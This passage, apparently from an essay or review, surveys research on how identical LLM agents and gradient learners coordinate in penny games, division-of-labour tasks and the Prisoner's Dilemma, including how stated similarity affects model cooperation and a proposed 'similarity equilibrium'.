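Of these experiments, this one comes closest to directly testing the contrast between the two penny games. Copies without a distinguishing input match perfectly but almost never divide the work, and one bit of difference is enough to change that. However, the experiment used a single model, and its prompts told the agents what kinds of division to look for. It therefore shows that copies can do this kind of reasoning, but doesn't show how often they would think of it themselves. When Yuan and colleagues removed the step about what each target requires, success in the mixed version dropped from 99.3% to 18.0%.

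The agents with identical prompts weren't exact duplicates even at temperature zero. They took something on about a fifth of their steps, which they could do only by choosing differently. Rounding differences, which can make a model's answers vary, could have caused the first difference in their choices, after which each saw a different history.

Raising the temperature to 0.7 increased their success rate only to 12.7%. A shared policy can do much better, because ten steps leave room for six collisions. If both agents chose evenly among the remaining targets at every step, they would collide with probability 1/8 when eight targets are left, 1/6 with six, 1/4 with four and 1/2 with two. They would then finish within ten steps about 98% of the time. The success rate is low because the model strongly prefers certain targets, and sampling at that temperature did little to weaken this preference.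 However, choosing evenly would work very badly for targets that both agents must choose together. The division-of-labour method handles both kinds of target.

Yuan and colleagues also reversed the order in which the second agent saw the targets. Agents that used ordinary reasoning then finished 94.7% of the games in which they had to divide the targets, up from 40.7%. When they had to choose the same target, their success fell from 96.7% to zero. Each agent still chose near the top of its own list, but the lists were now in opposite orders, so the agents chose different targets. With the division-of-labour method, success stayed above 93% in both versions. The agents often sorted the targets by name, which gave them a common order again.

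### Learners that start alike

The models in these experiments did not learn between choices, but agents that do learn can get stuck in the same way. *The Symmetry Trap* (Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that improve their policies by following a gradient, repeatedly making the small change that raises their payoff fastest. It proves that in symmetric games that reward players for acting differently, learners with identical starting points remain identical and converge to the symmetric mixed equilibrium.

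The mismatching penny game shows why. Let the two learners choose heads with probabilities $p$ and $q$, so that they win with probability $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$. A small increase in $p$ changes this at the rate $1-2q$, and a small increase in $q$ changes it at the rate $1-2p$. If each learner moves its own probability at the corresponding rate, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}(p-q)=2(p-q),\qquad \frac{d}{dt}(p+q-1)=-2(p+q-1).$$

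The first equation makes any difference between the learners grow, but a difference of zero stays zero. The second pulls the average of their two probabilities towards 1/2. Learners that start out identical therefore end up choosing heads with probability 1/2 and win half the time. If they start out differing by one part in a million, then after the difference doubles about 20 times, one always chooses heads and the other always chooses tails.

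The argument has the same form as the proof that identical processors can't elect a leader by exchanging messages. The argument assumes that the learners know the exact gradient. If they estimated it from their own random play, they would get slightly different estimates and their parameters would diverge, unless a developer pooled the estimates to train one set of parameters for all of them.

Karuturi and colleagues also derive a threshold below which differences in the agents' architecture are too small for them to escape. In the penny game above, any difference eventually grows, so the threshold must depend on something that game leaves out, perhaps the time available for training. They report that experiments, including some with language models playing repeated chicken, showed sharp changes at the predicted thresholds and large losses for populations of identical agents.

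Payoffs alone don't always show that agents are all making the same choice. *The Clone Game* describes cases in which agents earn the highest possible total payoff and none could gain by switching, yet they all make the same choice and a single attack works against them all.

### Do models use the fact that they are alike?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, copies don't need to differ. Whether they cooperate depends on whether each treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested this by telling nine models how similar they were to the other player, as a score from 0% to 100%. When similarity wasn't mentioned, all the modern models defected essentially every time. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with consistent cooperation starting somewhere between 60% and 80%.

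Of the other three models, GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, often giving the causal argument that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, where it did so 70% of the time, and stopped cooperating as the score rose further. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every level. These percentages come from ten samples per setting, so the smaller differences mean little.

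In their written reasoning, the models that cooperated mostly described cooperation as serving their own interests and rarely mentioned the total payoff, which suggests that they weren't simply being kind. Many treated the score as the probability that the other player would choose as they did. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* found that models cooperate as much with a correlated stranger as with a correlated copy, which supports this reading. It also found that the same instruction to be "rational" had opposite effects on different families of models, perhaps because they interpret rationality differently.

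Some of the results are harder to reconcile with careful reasoning about evidence. Three models cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that represented random noise, and some models cooperated much less when the prompt described the same measure in terms of differences. The word "similar" may itself cause some of the cooperation. The models were presumably also trained on many discussions of superrationality, so their behaviour can't settle whether causal or evidential reasoning is correct.

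The same paper proposes a "similarity equilibrium" to describe this reasoning. Suppose all players use the same strategy, and one who considers changing it assumes that each other player will make the same change with probability $b$ and otherwise keep the current strategy. The strategy is a similarity equilibrium if no change would raise that player's expected payoff. With $b=0$ this is a symmetric Nash equilibrium, and with $b=1$ it is the best strategy that everyone could share. With Hofstadter's payoffs, a player who considers abandoning mutual cooperation expects $b+5(1-b)$ instead of 3, so cooperation is stable when $b$ is at least 1/2.

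We can apply this idea to the two penny games. In the matching game, a player who switches from a coin toss to heads expects to win with probability

$$b+\frac{1-b}{2}=\frac{1+b}{2},$$

which is above 1/2 for any positive $b$. Even slight similarity therefore rules out the coin toss, leaving only the strategies that match every time. In the mismatching game, the same switch wins with probability $(1-b)/2$, so it never pays, and the coin toss remains an equilibrium at every level of similarity. Choosing a definite option is never an equilibrium there, because a player with $b<1$ would rather switch to the other option, and a player with $b=1$ would rather toss a coin. Models that reasoned this way would become more willing to commit to an option in the matching game as their similarity rose, and would keep randomising in the mismatching game.

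*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* covers games in which the players' interests partly conflict, so it doesn't test that prediction. The closest evidence comes from Ballestero and colleagues, who told some instances that their partners were identical to them. These instances wrote more about randomising, as the prediction would suggest, but still gave the same answer as their partners about a quarter of the time.
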